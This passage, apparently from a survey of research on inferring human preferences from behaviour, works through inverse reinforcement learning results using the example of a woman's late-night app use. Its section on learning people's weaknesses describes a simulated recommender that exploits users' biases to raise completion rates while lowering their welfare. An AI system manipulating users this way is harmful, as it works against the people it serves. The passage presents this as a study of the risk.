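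In one case, the same person takes three walks. Two end at the donut store and one at the cafe, which she reaches by Beth's detour. A Boltzmann model infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe walk as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, that she prefers the cafe. This probability rose when they lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices.

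A probability of 0.59 is only a mild leaning, and it depends on the priors. But the example shows that the option someone chose less often can still be the one she more probably prefers. The evidence is her route, since a person is more likely to take the long way round a donut store on purpose than by accident. A log of only where she ate would omit the route and show two donuts and one vegetarian meal. Maya's equivalent of the detour might be leaving her phone in the kitchen overnight, which the app would record as a night with no events.

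The model also treats the undiscounted utilities as what the person wants and the discounting as a bias. This is a built-in judgement, since her walks could not have shown whether the discounting was part of her preferences.

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences were sensible by comparing them with people's own. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks suggesting that she liked the cafe. They rated four explanations for the later walk from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it.

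In the second experiment, the judges had no information about earlier walks and did not know whether the person's beliefs were accurate. They wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's. In each case, the model's three leading explanations matched the judges', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency. The temptation explanation works only if the values of the cafe and the donuts fall within a narrow range, so it is less probable without other evidence.

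In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks that had produced the figure of 0.59, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points, which includes an even split. If each judge gave a single answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be nearer 14 points. The judges may therefore have had no shared view, so the result adds little support to the model's answer. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and false belief. But agreement with human judges can't show that an inference is correct if the judges make the same mistakes as the program.

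### Learning the biases from data

Evans and colleagues had to write each bias into the program by hand. People have many other biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could instead learn how a person plans from examples of her behaviour.

The researchers had to make some assumptions, because others had proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough to infer preferences without them. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they tried two further assumptions separately. One was that the machine is given what the person wants in some of the tasks, so that it can learn how she pursues a known goal. The other was that her planning is close to optimal. Without an assumption like these, skilled behaviour would fit equally well with a person who wants the opposite of what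 she achieves and is perfectly bad at getting it.

The demonstrators were all simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version. The machine inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, then planned its own route to collect them. Its score was the share of the maximum possible true reward that this route would earn.

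| How the machine got its choice model | Average score |
|---|---|
| It assumed optimal planning | 67.0% |
| It assumed Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| It learned the planning from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| It started from near-optimal planning and learned the rest | 86.4% |
| It learned everything with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases beat both of the usual assumptions, but only with a near-optimal start. Without that start (last row), the machine inferred almost nothing useful about the rewards, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the successful versions did. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had it predict an optimal demonstrator's next steps, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that had the start. This shows directly that a machine can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring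 what they want.

The neural network also planned less accurately than a conventional algorithm. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, against roughly 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results seem more mixed. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones when the demonstrators were biased but not noisy. With noisy demonstrators it was unreliable, and its score fell below 10% for two of the six types. It averaged only 71.9% over all demonstrators.

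The assumptions would be hard to satisfy with a real person's log. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A machine might have an exact description of what Maya wants when she plays chess on her phone, but how she plans an attack may have little to do with how she decides when to go to bed.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

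No model of human choice will be perfect. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether small errors in the model produce only small errors in the inferred preferences. If they do, improving the model should lead to steadily better results.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by proving that when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, a choice model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a hugely wrong reward function. In the proof, the model's errors fall exactly on the recorded actions. For example, a log might show a driver turning the wheel by 12.31 degrees, when she has a special fondness for that angle but not for 12.30 or 12.32. Her overall behaviour would hardly differ from the model's predictions, but the reward function inferred from that one recorded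 action would be wrong.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide with the data in this way, so Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that rule such quirks out. They found that under one condition, strong log-concavity, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice model. Strong log-concavity means roughly that preferences respond smoothly and in one direction. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. Many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

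A proportional limit can still permit large errors. For a short-sighted person, the formula limits how far the model's predictions can stray from her behaviour, based on the gap between the discount factor γ the machine assumes and the one she uses. With two possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200. On the same scale, the difference between a 70% and a 50% chance of opening the app is 0.08. A better estimate of γ always tightens the limit, but a limit of 200 offers no practical protection.

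Their experiments were more encouraging. In simulations with overconfident, short-sighted and inexperienced demonstrators, small errors in the choice model came with only small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with a model of how these people actually played. This is one of the few tests with human data, but the goal to be inferred was a single number, and the researchers already knew it.

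In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking of all courses of action only if nothing except β is wrong. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choice loses this guarantee if anything in it is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how large the error could get on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every course of action identically. If the machine's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error can reach at least 0.5, the point at which the inferred preferences have almost nothing to do with the real ones. The same holds if the machine is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

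A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in inferred preferences. Suppose someone's discount factor is 0.99 a day, and an option gives her $99,000 today but requires her to repay $100,000 tomorrow. The repayment counts for 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000, so the loan is worth nothing to her and she is indifferent to it. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.98 values the repayment at 98,000 and the loan at +1,000. To explain her recorded indifference, it must infer that she dislikes something else about the option by 1,000. With a larger loan, it would infer a larger dislike.

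This is a worst case, because it needs large gains and losses that almost cancel out over time. Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers might avoid such cases by restricting which reward functions the machine may consider, but then they have to be sure that the true one is still included. The proofs assume exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate considered other kinds in a 2025 paper.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure error. Suppose Maya prefers sleep to the app by 0.02, and the machine infers that she prefers the app by 0.02. Hong and colleagues measure the squared distance between the true and inferred values, so they count this as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate compare only the rankings, so they count it as the largest possible error. They object that the distance can be small even when the inferred preferences are the complete reverse of the person's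 true ones. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true in practice.

The better measure depends on the use. If a machine makes one decision for Maya between options she is nearly indifferent to, getting her preference backwards does her little harm. The same mistake matters much more if the machine makes that decision every night for ten years, or treats the inferred ranking as a goal to pursue as far as it can.

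### When irrational choices are more informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a machine can sometimes learn more from a person who makes mistakes than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows exactly how that person errs.

If Maya chose perfectly, the record would show ten early nights out of ten whether she preferred sleep slightly or overwhelmingly. If her choices are noisy, a slight preference might produce six early nights and an overwhelming one ten. The machine can therefore use her mistakes to infer how strongly she prefers sleep, provided it has an accurate estimate of how noisy her choices are.

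Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A car had to merge into traffic, and the machine had to infer which of four sets of priorities the driver had, including how much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their priorities, so the machine learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a great deal about speed. Observing these short-sighted drivers removed about half of the machine's initial uncertainty about their priorities. In a separate set of small random problems, they tested eight kinds of irrationality. For seven of them, at least one degree of the bias made the person's wants easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

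The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When it treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. For Maya, this suggests that roughly allowing for temptation may help more than estimating β precisely.

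*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a related difficulty, which is how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning what they like. If all we can assume is that a person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that in the long run she does about as well on average as if she had made the best fixed choice from the start, there is no general guarantee of recovering her preferences. Someone who quickly finds her favourite restaurant and always returns to it may reveal very little about how she would rank the others. A Boltzmann-rational learner keeps trying inferior options, choosing better options more often, and this puts a limit on the largest error in the inferred preferences that depends on how often she visited each situation. But the paper also notes that this model is unrealistic, because she would need to know the exact value of every option, including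 those she is still learning about.

Chan and colleagues used only simulated people because they could not choose a real person's biases and had no independent way to find out what she wanted. To check an inference about what someone wants from her behaviour, an experimenter must already know what she wants. Asking her or watching her more closely requires further assumptions about how her answers and actions relate to what she wants.

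## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing everything a person would ever do is not enough to work out what she wants.

A person can be modelled as a pair, a reward function and a choice model. Together they produce her policy, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. The machine observes the policy and has to infer the pair from it. But different pairs can produce the same policy, just as 3 and 4, 2 and 6, and −3 and −4 all multiply to 12.

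### Any wants fit any behaviour

The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some choice model produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a choice model that produces the policy whatever the person wants. Suppose someone claims that Maya cares only about collecting stamps. The claim fits her record perfectly if it is paired with a choice model under which she opens the app on those seven nights and goes to bed on the other three, whatever she wants. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

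Such a choice model is silly, and it seems natural to consider only sensible ones. But the machine then needs a view of which choice models are sensible before it looks at the record. In Bayesian terms, the probability of Maya's behaviour given her wants is an average over choice models:

P(behaviour | wants) = Σ P(behaviour | wants, choice model) × P(choice model)

Without the last term, the sum cannot be calculated. The earlier calculation for Maya avoided this problem by giving the Boltzmann model a probability of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be, which Gabriel also raised.

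### Three absurd explanations of Maya

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because each copies the policy into one half and leaves the other half almost empty.

| Explanation | Choice model | Reward function | How a helpful machine would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya gets exactly what she wants | She takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did each night, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
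| Maya perfectly defeats her own wants | She takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | Reverse every choice she makes |
| Maya wants nothing and acts by fixed habit | She follows a script | 0 for everything | Do anything, since nothing matters to her |

All three give her ten nights a probability of 1. The best of the candidates in the earlier calculation gave them a probability of 0.00222, so on fit alone the absurd explanations win easily. (The formal model has no randomness, so something about each night, such as the day of the week, has to account for why she chose differently.)

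*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the first explanation that covers noisy behaviour. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, the fit is again perfect, but the machine has only rewritten the record as a list of wants.

Two bits of information would be enough to rule out these three pairs, but similar pairs would remain. For example, Maya could act by fixed habit on weekdays and get exactly what she wants at weekends.

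### Why more nights do not help

The theorem assumes the machine already has Maya's full policy, so it can predict what she would do on every future night, with a new phone, after an argument or for a payment of $50. Observing her further would add no information.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to reduce. If a person always chooses optimally, observing her in enough different environments narrows down what she wants. But this depends on knowing that she chooses optimally. Suppose the app removes autoplay and Maya watches less. She may have found autoplay convenient, so that the app is now worse for her, or it may have kept her watching against her wishes. Both explanations predict the same drop in viewing, and either could be adjusted to fit the results of further experiments.

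A machine that has to act despite this ambiguity could do very badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied machines whose reward signal may be false, which is mathematically much the same problem. They measured regret, the gap between the true reward a machine gets and the most it could have got. If the signal could be wrong in any way, every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

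The proof pairs every reward function with an opposite that scores high wherever the original scores low. Both fit the evidence equally well, and whatever the machine gains under one it loses under the other. Suppose the machine chooses between the app and sleep for Maya on ten more nights. Either the app is worth 1 a night and sleep 0, or the reverse. If the machine picks the app on n nights, its regret is 10 − n in the first case and n in the second. The safest plan is five nights of each, which guarantees a regret of 5 out of a possible 10.

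This is a worst case. It doesn't mean that the mirror image is likely, only that the record can't make it less so.

### Why simpler explanations are not enough

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the absurd explanations of Maya's behaviour, even though they look contrived.

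Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The shortest program that produces a pair fitting Maya's behaviour needs only one more instruction, which applies the choice model to the reward function, to become a program for her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so the shortest program for each absurd pair can't be much longer than the one we started with. Similarly, adding a couple of minus signs to a program for a sensible pair makes it describe someone who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

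These steps are proofs as long as the programming language is "reasonable", meaning here that it can express such operations briefly. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language in general, and someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long.

The remaining step, that a sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it informally, since a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem. A sensible pair must specify how far a person falls short of her own wants in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how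 strong it is in each person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and that thinkers have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that a sensible pair is complicated, but so is Maya's behaviour. If her behaviour really does come from wants and lapses, describing them might be the shortest way to describe it. The argument would also seem to undermine physics, since someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that has ever happened. Physicists can answer that their laws are vastly shorter than the list. Nobody has yet found an account of human wants and mistakes that shortens the description of behaviour nearly as much, so the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

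If it is false, a sensible pair could be the simplest, but the machine would still have to reject the opposite pair because its program is a few symbols longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a program's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make the opposite pair 1,024 times less probable. But the size of the difference, and even which pair is shorter, depends on a programming language that somebody chose before the machine had any data about Maya.

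A reviewer of the draft submitted to the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) also worried that the argument leaves out differences in program length up to a constant, which could be large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and considered it the paper's real contribution because they thought the regret result added little to that of Everitt and colleagues. Penalising slow programs doesn't make the inference work either, since the fixed-habit explanation runs about as fast as the policy.

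### When the choice model is right and the wants are still unclear

Even if the machine has exactly the right model of how a person chooses, more than one reward function can fit her behaviour. If she is Boltzmann-rational and discounts the future exponentially, this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the machine observed her, because the same course of action is best under all of those reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that this guarantee fails for every other kind of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, which seems to describe people better.

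Their example of time inconsistency is a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a utility of 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 before the purchase. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A naive person therefore buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it.

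A very different set of wants would produce the same behaviour. Someone might love signing up for things but feel 40 points of guilt at the next step if she owns a membership, whether or not she exercises.

| | Ordinary gym-goer | Guilty enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | +19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Benefits of exercise | +30 | +30 |
| Buying and exercising, as it looks beforehand | +1 | +1 |
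| Exercising rather than going home, once she has bought | −1 | −1 |
| Buying and exercising, with no discounting | +13 | −7 |

Both women face the same differences in value at every decision, so they make the same choices and errors at the same rates. But a machine that gave equal weight to all three steps should help the first woman get to the gym and keep the second away from the sign-up desk.

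An experiment could distinguish the two women by offering each of them the membership as a gift, with no signing up. The first would tend to accept it and the second to refuse. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise suggests that experiments in changed environments could sometimes identify a person's rewards. This one can because the machine already has an accurate description of how each woman discounts the future.

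The proofs cover nearly all tasks that end after a limited number of steps and give the person some control over what happens next. The ambiguity is harmless if the machine is used only to predict what she will do in the same situation. It matters when the machine plans on her behalf and discounts the future differently than she does, as it would if it treated her impatience as a mistake.

Ordinary training of language models has a milder form of this problem. Raters choose between answers, and a machine learns from their choices how to score answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these scores can produce useful systems, but the choices only partly determine the scores, and only for the kinds of answer the raters compared. Treating the scores as a measure of people's welfare therefore requires further argument.

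### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People do infer each other's wants, and they often agree. Maya's friend would not seriously consider that she wants nothing, or that she perfectly defeats her own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people succeed even though behaviour alone is not enough, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These are normative assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake.

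Many of the assumptions needed to separate wants from mistakes are too obvious for anyone to state. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They note that programmers may build such assumptions into a system without realising it, for instance by correcting what look like obvious errors in its data.

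Shared assumptions can still be wrong, and people don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where people disagree about which choices are rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers, so a machine that adopted their view of rationality would end up with a different view depending on whether it learned it before or after the argument.

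Speech is also behaviour, so what Maya says is already part of her policy. She said that she wanted to sleep earlier, and on some mornings she might say that she regrets staying up, but the fixed-habit explanation can cover these remarks by adding them to the script. Her words become evidence about her wants only if the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say. This modest assumption is very useful, because every complaint and apology then helps to separate wants from lapses. The machine must still work out which remarks to believe, since people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

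Biology might help by showing how a decision came about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two aims are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If her decisions came from a computer program, we could identify her aim by reading the code. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call when they were bad.

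This works only if the part of the code labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance, and brains have no such labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that a perfect model of the brain would not help without a further rule for translating it into beliefs, preferences and biases. Brain data could still make some explanations much less plausible, such as the one in which Maya has no wants at all, but only after someone decides what a want looks like in a brain.

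Psychology also depends on such assumptions, though in a less troubling way. The experimenters who studied social security numbers called the effect a bias because they assumed that the digits have nothing to do with the value of chocolate. Almost everyone would agree, and a machine could safely adopt a long list of such findings. They are less useful for Maya, because measuring how steeply she discounts tomorrow's rest doesn't show whether doing so is a mistake.

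Another approach is to train the machine on examples that come with the right answers. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the choice model and trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test, and on simulated robot tasks it could infer goals from very poor demonstrations. However, new behaviour must resemble the training examples, and somebody must know the true reward in each of those examples. An experimenter who has decided where a robot arm should reach already knows it. For bedtimes, researchers would need a group of people whose real wants they already knew, and the machine would learn any assumptions behind those labels.

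### What a language model may have absorbed

Large language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour, so they may have picked up people's normative assumptions without anyone having to write them down. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they have. In one experiment, models inferred what a person liked from which set of objects the person chose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences over 47 such observations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges.

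Liu and colleagues also asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people had been.

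Earlier psychological research had found that people, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are. So a language model can apparently learn how people judge each other, including this mistake. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict gambles better. But if models and human judges assume too much rationality, both will tend to take Maya's seven nights as a sign that she wants the app.

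All of these sources still require assumptions, although several need only weak ones. The theorem rules out inferring people's wants from their behaviour without any assumptions, but nobody has to avoid making them. The harder cases are those where reasonable people disagree about whether a behaviour reflects a want or a mistake.

### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

A machine that learns to separate Maya's wants from her mistakes will also learn what her mistakes are. Gorman and Armstrong warn that it could use this knowledge to exploit her. They simulated a service that offers each user one video a day, chosen from a thousand, and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to her tastes, such as genre and storyline, and five are tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes a video is

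exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Only the match with her tastes benefits her. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, and doing something else is worth 0.

For example, a video that suits her tastes perfectly but uses the wrong tricks (Δ_p² = 0.8) is worth +10 to her, and she has a 45% chance of watching it to the end. One that suits her less well but exploits her weaknesses (Δ_R² = 0.15, Δ_p² = 0.1) is worth −5 to her, but the service will offer her this one because she has a 78% chance of finishing it.

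In a simulation of 150 users, a system with information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos, but their average reward was around −2.4. When a system always picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, but their average reward was around +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then deducing values from behaviour.

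The numbers come from a formula the authors chose, so they don't show how much harm real apps do. The simulation also supports the proposed remedy less than it supports the warning. A system that started with information only about users' tastes served them better at first, but it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its choices became more like those of the system that had full information. Withholding the information only delayed the harm, because the service was still designed to maximise completed videos. A system designed to maximise the users' own reward could use the same information to avoid the tricks that work on them. But inferring wants from behaviour requires a model of people's mistakes, and a company that builds one to help Maya get to sleep could also use it to keep her watching.

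## When people say one thing and mean or do another

Maya says she wants to sleep earlier, but on most nights she opens the app. At least four explanations fit both her remark and her record, and each calls for a different correction.

| What happened | In Maya's case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She spoke loosely | "I want to sleep earlier" was a polite way to end a phone call | Working out what she meant from the situation |
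| She hid what she wants | Her friend disapproves of phones in bed, so she claimed to agree | Asking her in private |
| She is wrong about herself | She believes early nights make her happier, but she felt no better after the three she had | Asking how she felt after each night, instead of what she wants in general |
| She meant it and failed | She put the phone down at eleven and picked it up again at 11.40 | Keeping her words as evidence of what she wants, and finding out what got in the way |

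Choosing the wrong correction does harm. A machine that treats Maya's words as politeness, when she meant them and failed to act on them, will go on offering her videos at midnight. It may lock an app she enjoys if it treats a polite remark as a goal she failed to meet.

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because Maya is sincere in both. How she feels afterwards can help distinguish them. Someone who lacks self-control tends to regret her evenings on the app, while someone who is wrong about herself may be content with them and still believe she ought to sleep more. But people also voice regret because others expect it, so the machine may have to rule out concealment first.

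### Hiding a preference from other people

The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of concealment preference falsification, meaning misrepresenting what one wants because of how other people might react. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argued that people who do this also mislead one another, since each hears only what the others are willing to say.

Suppose ten colleagues all dislike a work chat that runs until midnight. One of them will complain whatever happens. The other nine will each complain only after enough people have already done so, and the numbers they need are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The record then contains one complaint and nine cheerful replies. If one of the two people who needed two complaints needed only one, all ten would complain in turn. The ten people want the same thing in both cases, and only one of them has become slightly more willing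 to complain, but inferring their preferences by counting complaints would give opposite results. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

The natural remedy is to let people answer where nobody can hold the answer against them, which survey researchers do with a technique called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in secret, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of the group say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true answer is "yes" for about 20% of the group. The method protects individuals because a "yes" from any one person raises the probability that it is their true answer from 20% to only 33%.

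A machine should not assume that people hide their preferences whenever they have an audience, though. When X hid the names of people who liked a post, likes for accounts that were risky to endorse did not detectably rise.

### How a listener works out what a speaker meant

A formal theory of loose speech treats a speaker's choice of words much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a choice of actions. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) sets out the basic version, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012. The model has three layers. A literal listener knows only what words mean. A speaker chooses words that will convey the intended meaning to that listener. A pragmatic listener infers what led the speaker to choose those words.

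In the standard example, a speaker has one of three objects in mind: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may say only one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" has an even chance of picking the right blue object, while one who hears "circle" is certain to be right because there is only one circle.

Now suppose the speaker chooses each word in proportion to how often it would work. If she means the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so she says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" and considers all three objects equally likely therefore compares 1/2 with 1/3 and concludes that there is a 60% chance she means the square. Although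 "blue" fits both objects equally well, the listener favours the square because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

This basic model cannot handle irony. The literal listener never connects "amazing weather" with a blizzard, so a speaker who wants to describe a blizzard would never use those words. Kao and Goodman solved this problem in 2015 by giving the speaker more possible purposes. She may want to convey the weather itself, whether she feels good or bad about it, or how strongly she feels. "Amazing" is false as a description of a blizzard, but it correctly conveys a strong feeling, and a listener who can see the snow will work out that the feeling is bad. *(RSA)^2* (2025) presents a newer listener model for figurative language and compares it with a rebuilt version of Kao and Goodman's, using ironic remarks about the weather shown in nine pictures.

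People in these experiments saw the picture, but a stored post often comes without one. If Maya writes "So glad I stayed up until two watching a man restore a tractor", a reader can't tell that she is being sarcastic without knowing that she had a meeting at eight. The video app records when she stopped watching, her calendar has the meeting, and the social network has the post, so perhaps no single company has enough context to tell.

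### Treating an instruction as evidence

Instructions are loose speech too, because nobody lists every condition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the reward function someone writes for it as evidence of what that person wants, not as the definition of it. The paper compares this to hearing "some of the apples are red". The listener concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

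Their main assumption is that people pick instructions that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(instruction | wants) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" means how well the person would do, judged by what she really wants, if the machine followed the instruction in those situations. This is the same Boltzmann model, applied to choosing an instruction instead of a video.

Suppose Maya can ask her assistant for videos that are "quiet" or "quiet and short", and she says "quiet". The assistant starts by giving equal probability to two possibilities. Either she doesn't care about length and any quiet video is worth 1 to her, or she minds very long videos, so that a quiet eight-hour one is worth −1. Let β be 1. The conclusion the assistant should draw depends on which videos were in the app when she spoke.

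| When she spoke, the app had | Chance she would say "quiet" if she minds long videos | Chance if she doesn't | Probability that she minds, after she says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ten-minute videos | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten-minute and eight-hour videos in equal numbers | 27% | 50% | 35% |

If every video was short, both instructions would have worked equally well, so her choice is no evidence of whether she minds long ones. If half of them ran for eight hours, someone who minded would probably have said so, and her silence is mild evidence that she doesn't mind.

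Now suppose the app adds eight-hour videos a month after she spoke. A literal machine treats long and short videos as equally good, because her instruction doesn't mention length. The other machine is designed to allow for the fact that she had no reason to mention length, so it remains uncertain whether length matters to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the machine picks the action whose worst outcome, across everything she might plausibly want, is best. A ten-minute video is worth 1 to her in either case and an eight-hour one might be worth −1, so the machine plays the ten-minute one.

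They tested the method in simulated grids called Lavaland. An engineer, Alice, rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. Her practice maps contain only dirt and grass, so she never thinks of lava, but lava covers 5% of the new maps. A robot that took her reward function literally drove straight through it. A robot that treated the function as evidence of what she wanted avoided lava reliably when its sensors labelled each kind of ground, and also did well with raw measurements and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The literal robot was then likely to encounter lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The other robot faced a harder inference, because it had to find a reward function that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also work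 out how uncertain to be about that function.

The study had no human participants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, so they expect that it will have to ask follow-up questions. Their model also assumes that Alice's errors are random, but people may forget the same things every time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) formulates the problem so that the machine must already know which instructions the designer could have given and what behaviour each would have produced. That is plausible when an engineer is working with test maps. But when the instruction is a remark that Maya typed into a chat three years ago, nobody has a list of what else she might have written or what she was picturing at the time.

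### Teaching or merely acting

People who know that a feed learns from their behaviour sometimes press buttons to train it. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, cite earlier research on users who click "like" on other posts in the hope of seeing fewer of the kind they dislike. A like can therefore be a reaction to a post or an attempt to train the feed, and the record looks the same in both cases.

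Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it does more damage to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or teaching for ordinary behaviour. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If the grass is allowed and she is just going somewhere, she is equally likely to take either route. If the grass is allowed and she is teaching, she will always cross it to show the robot that it may do so too.

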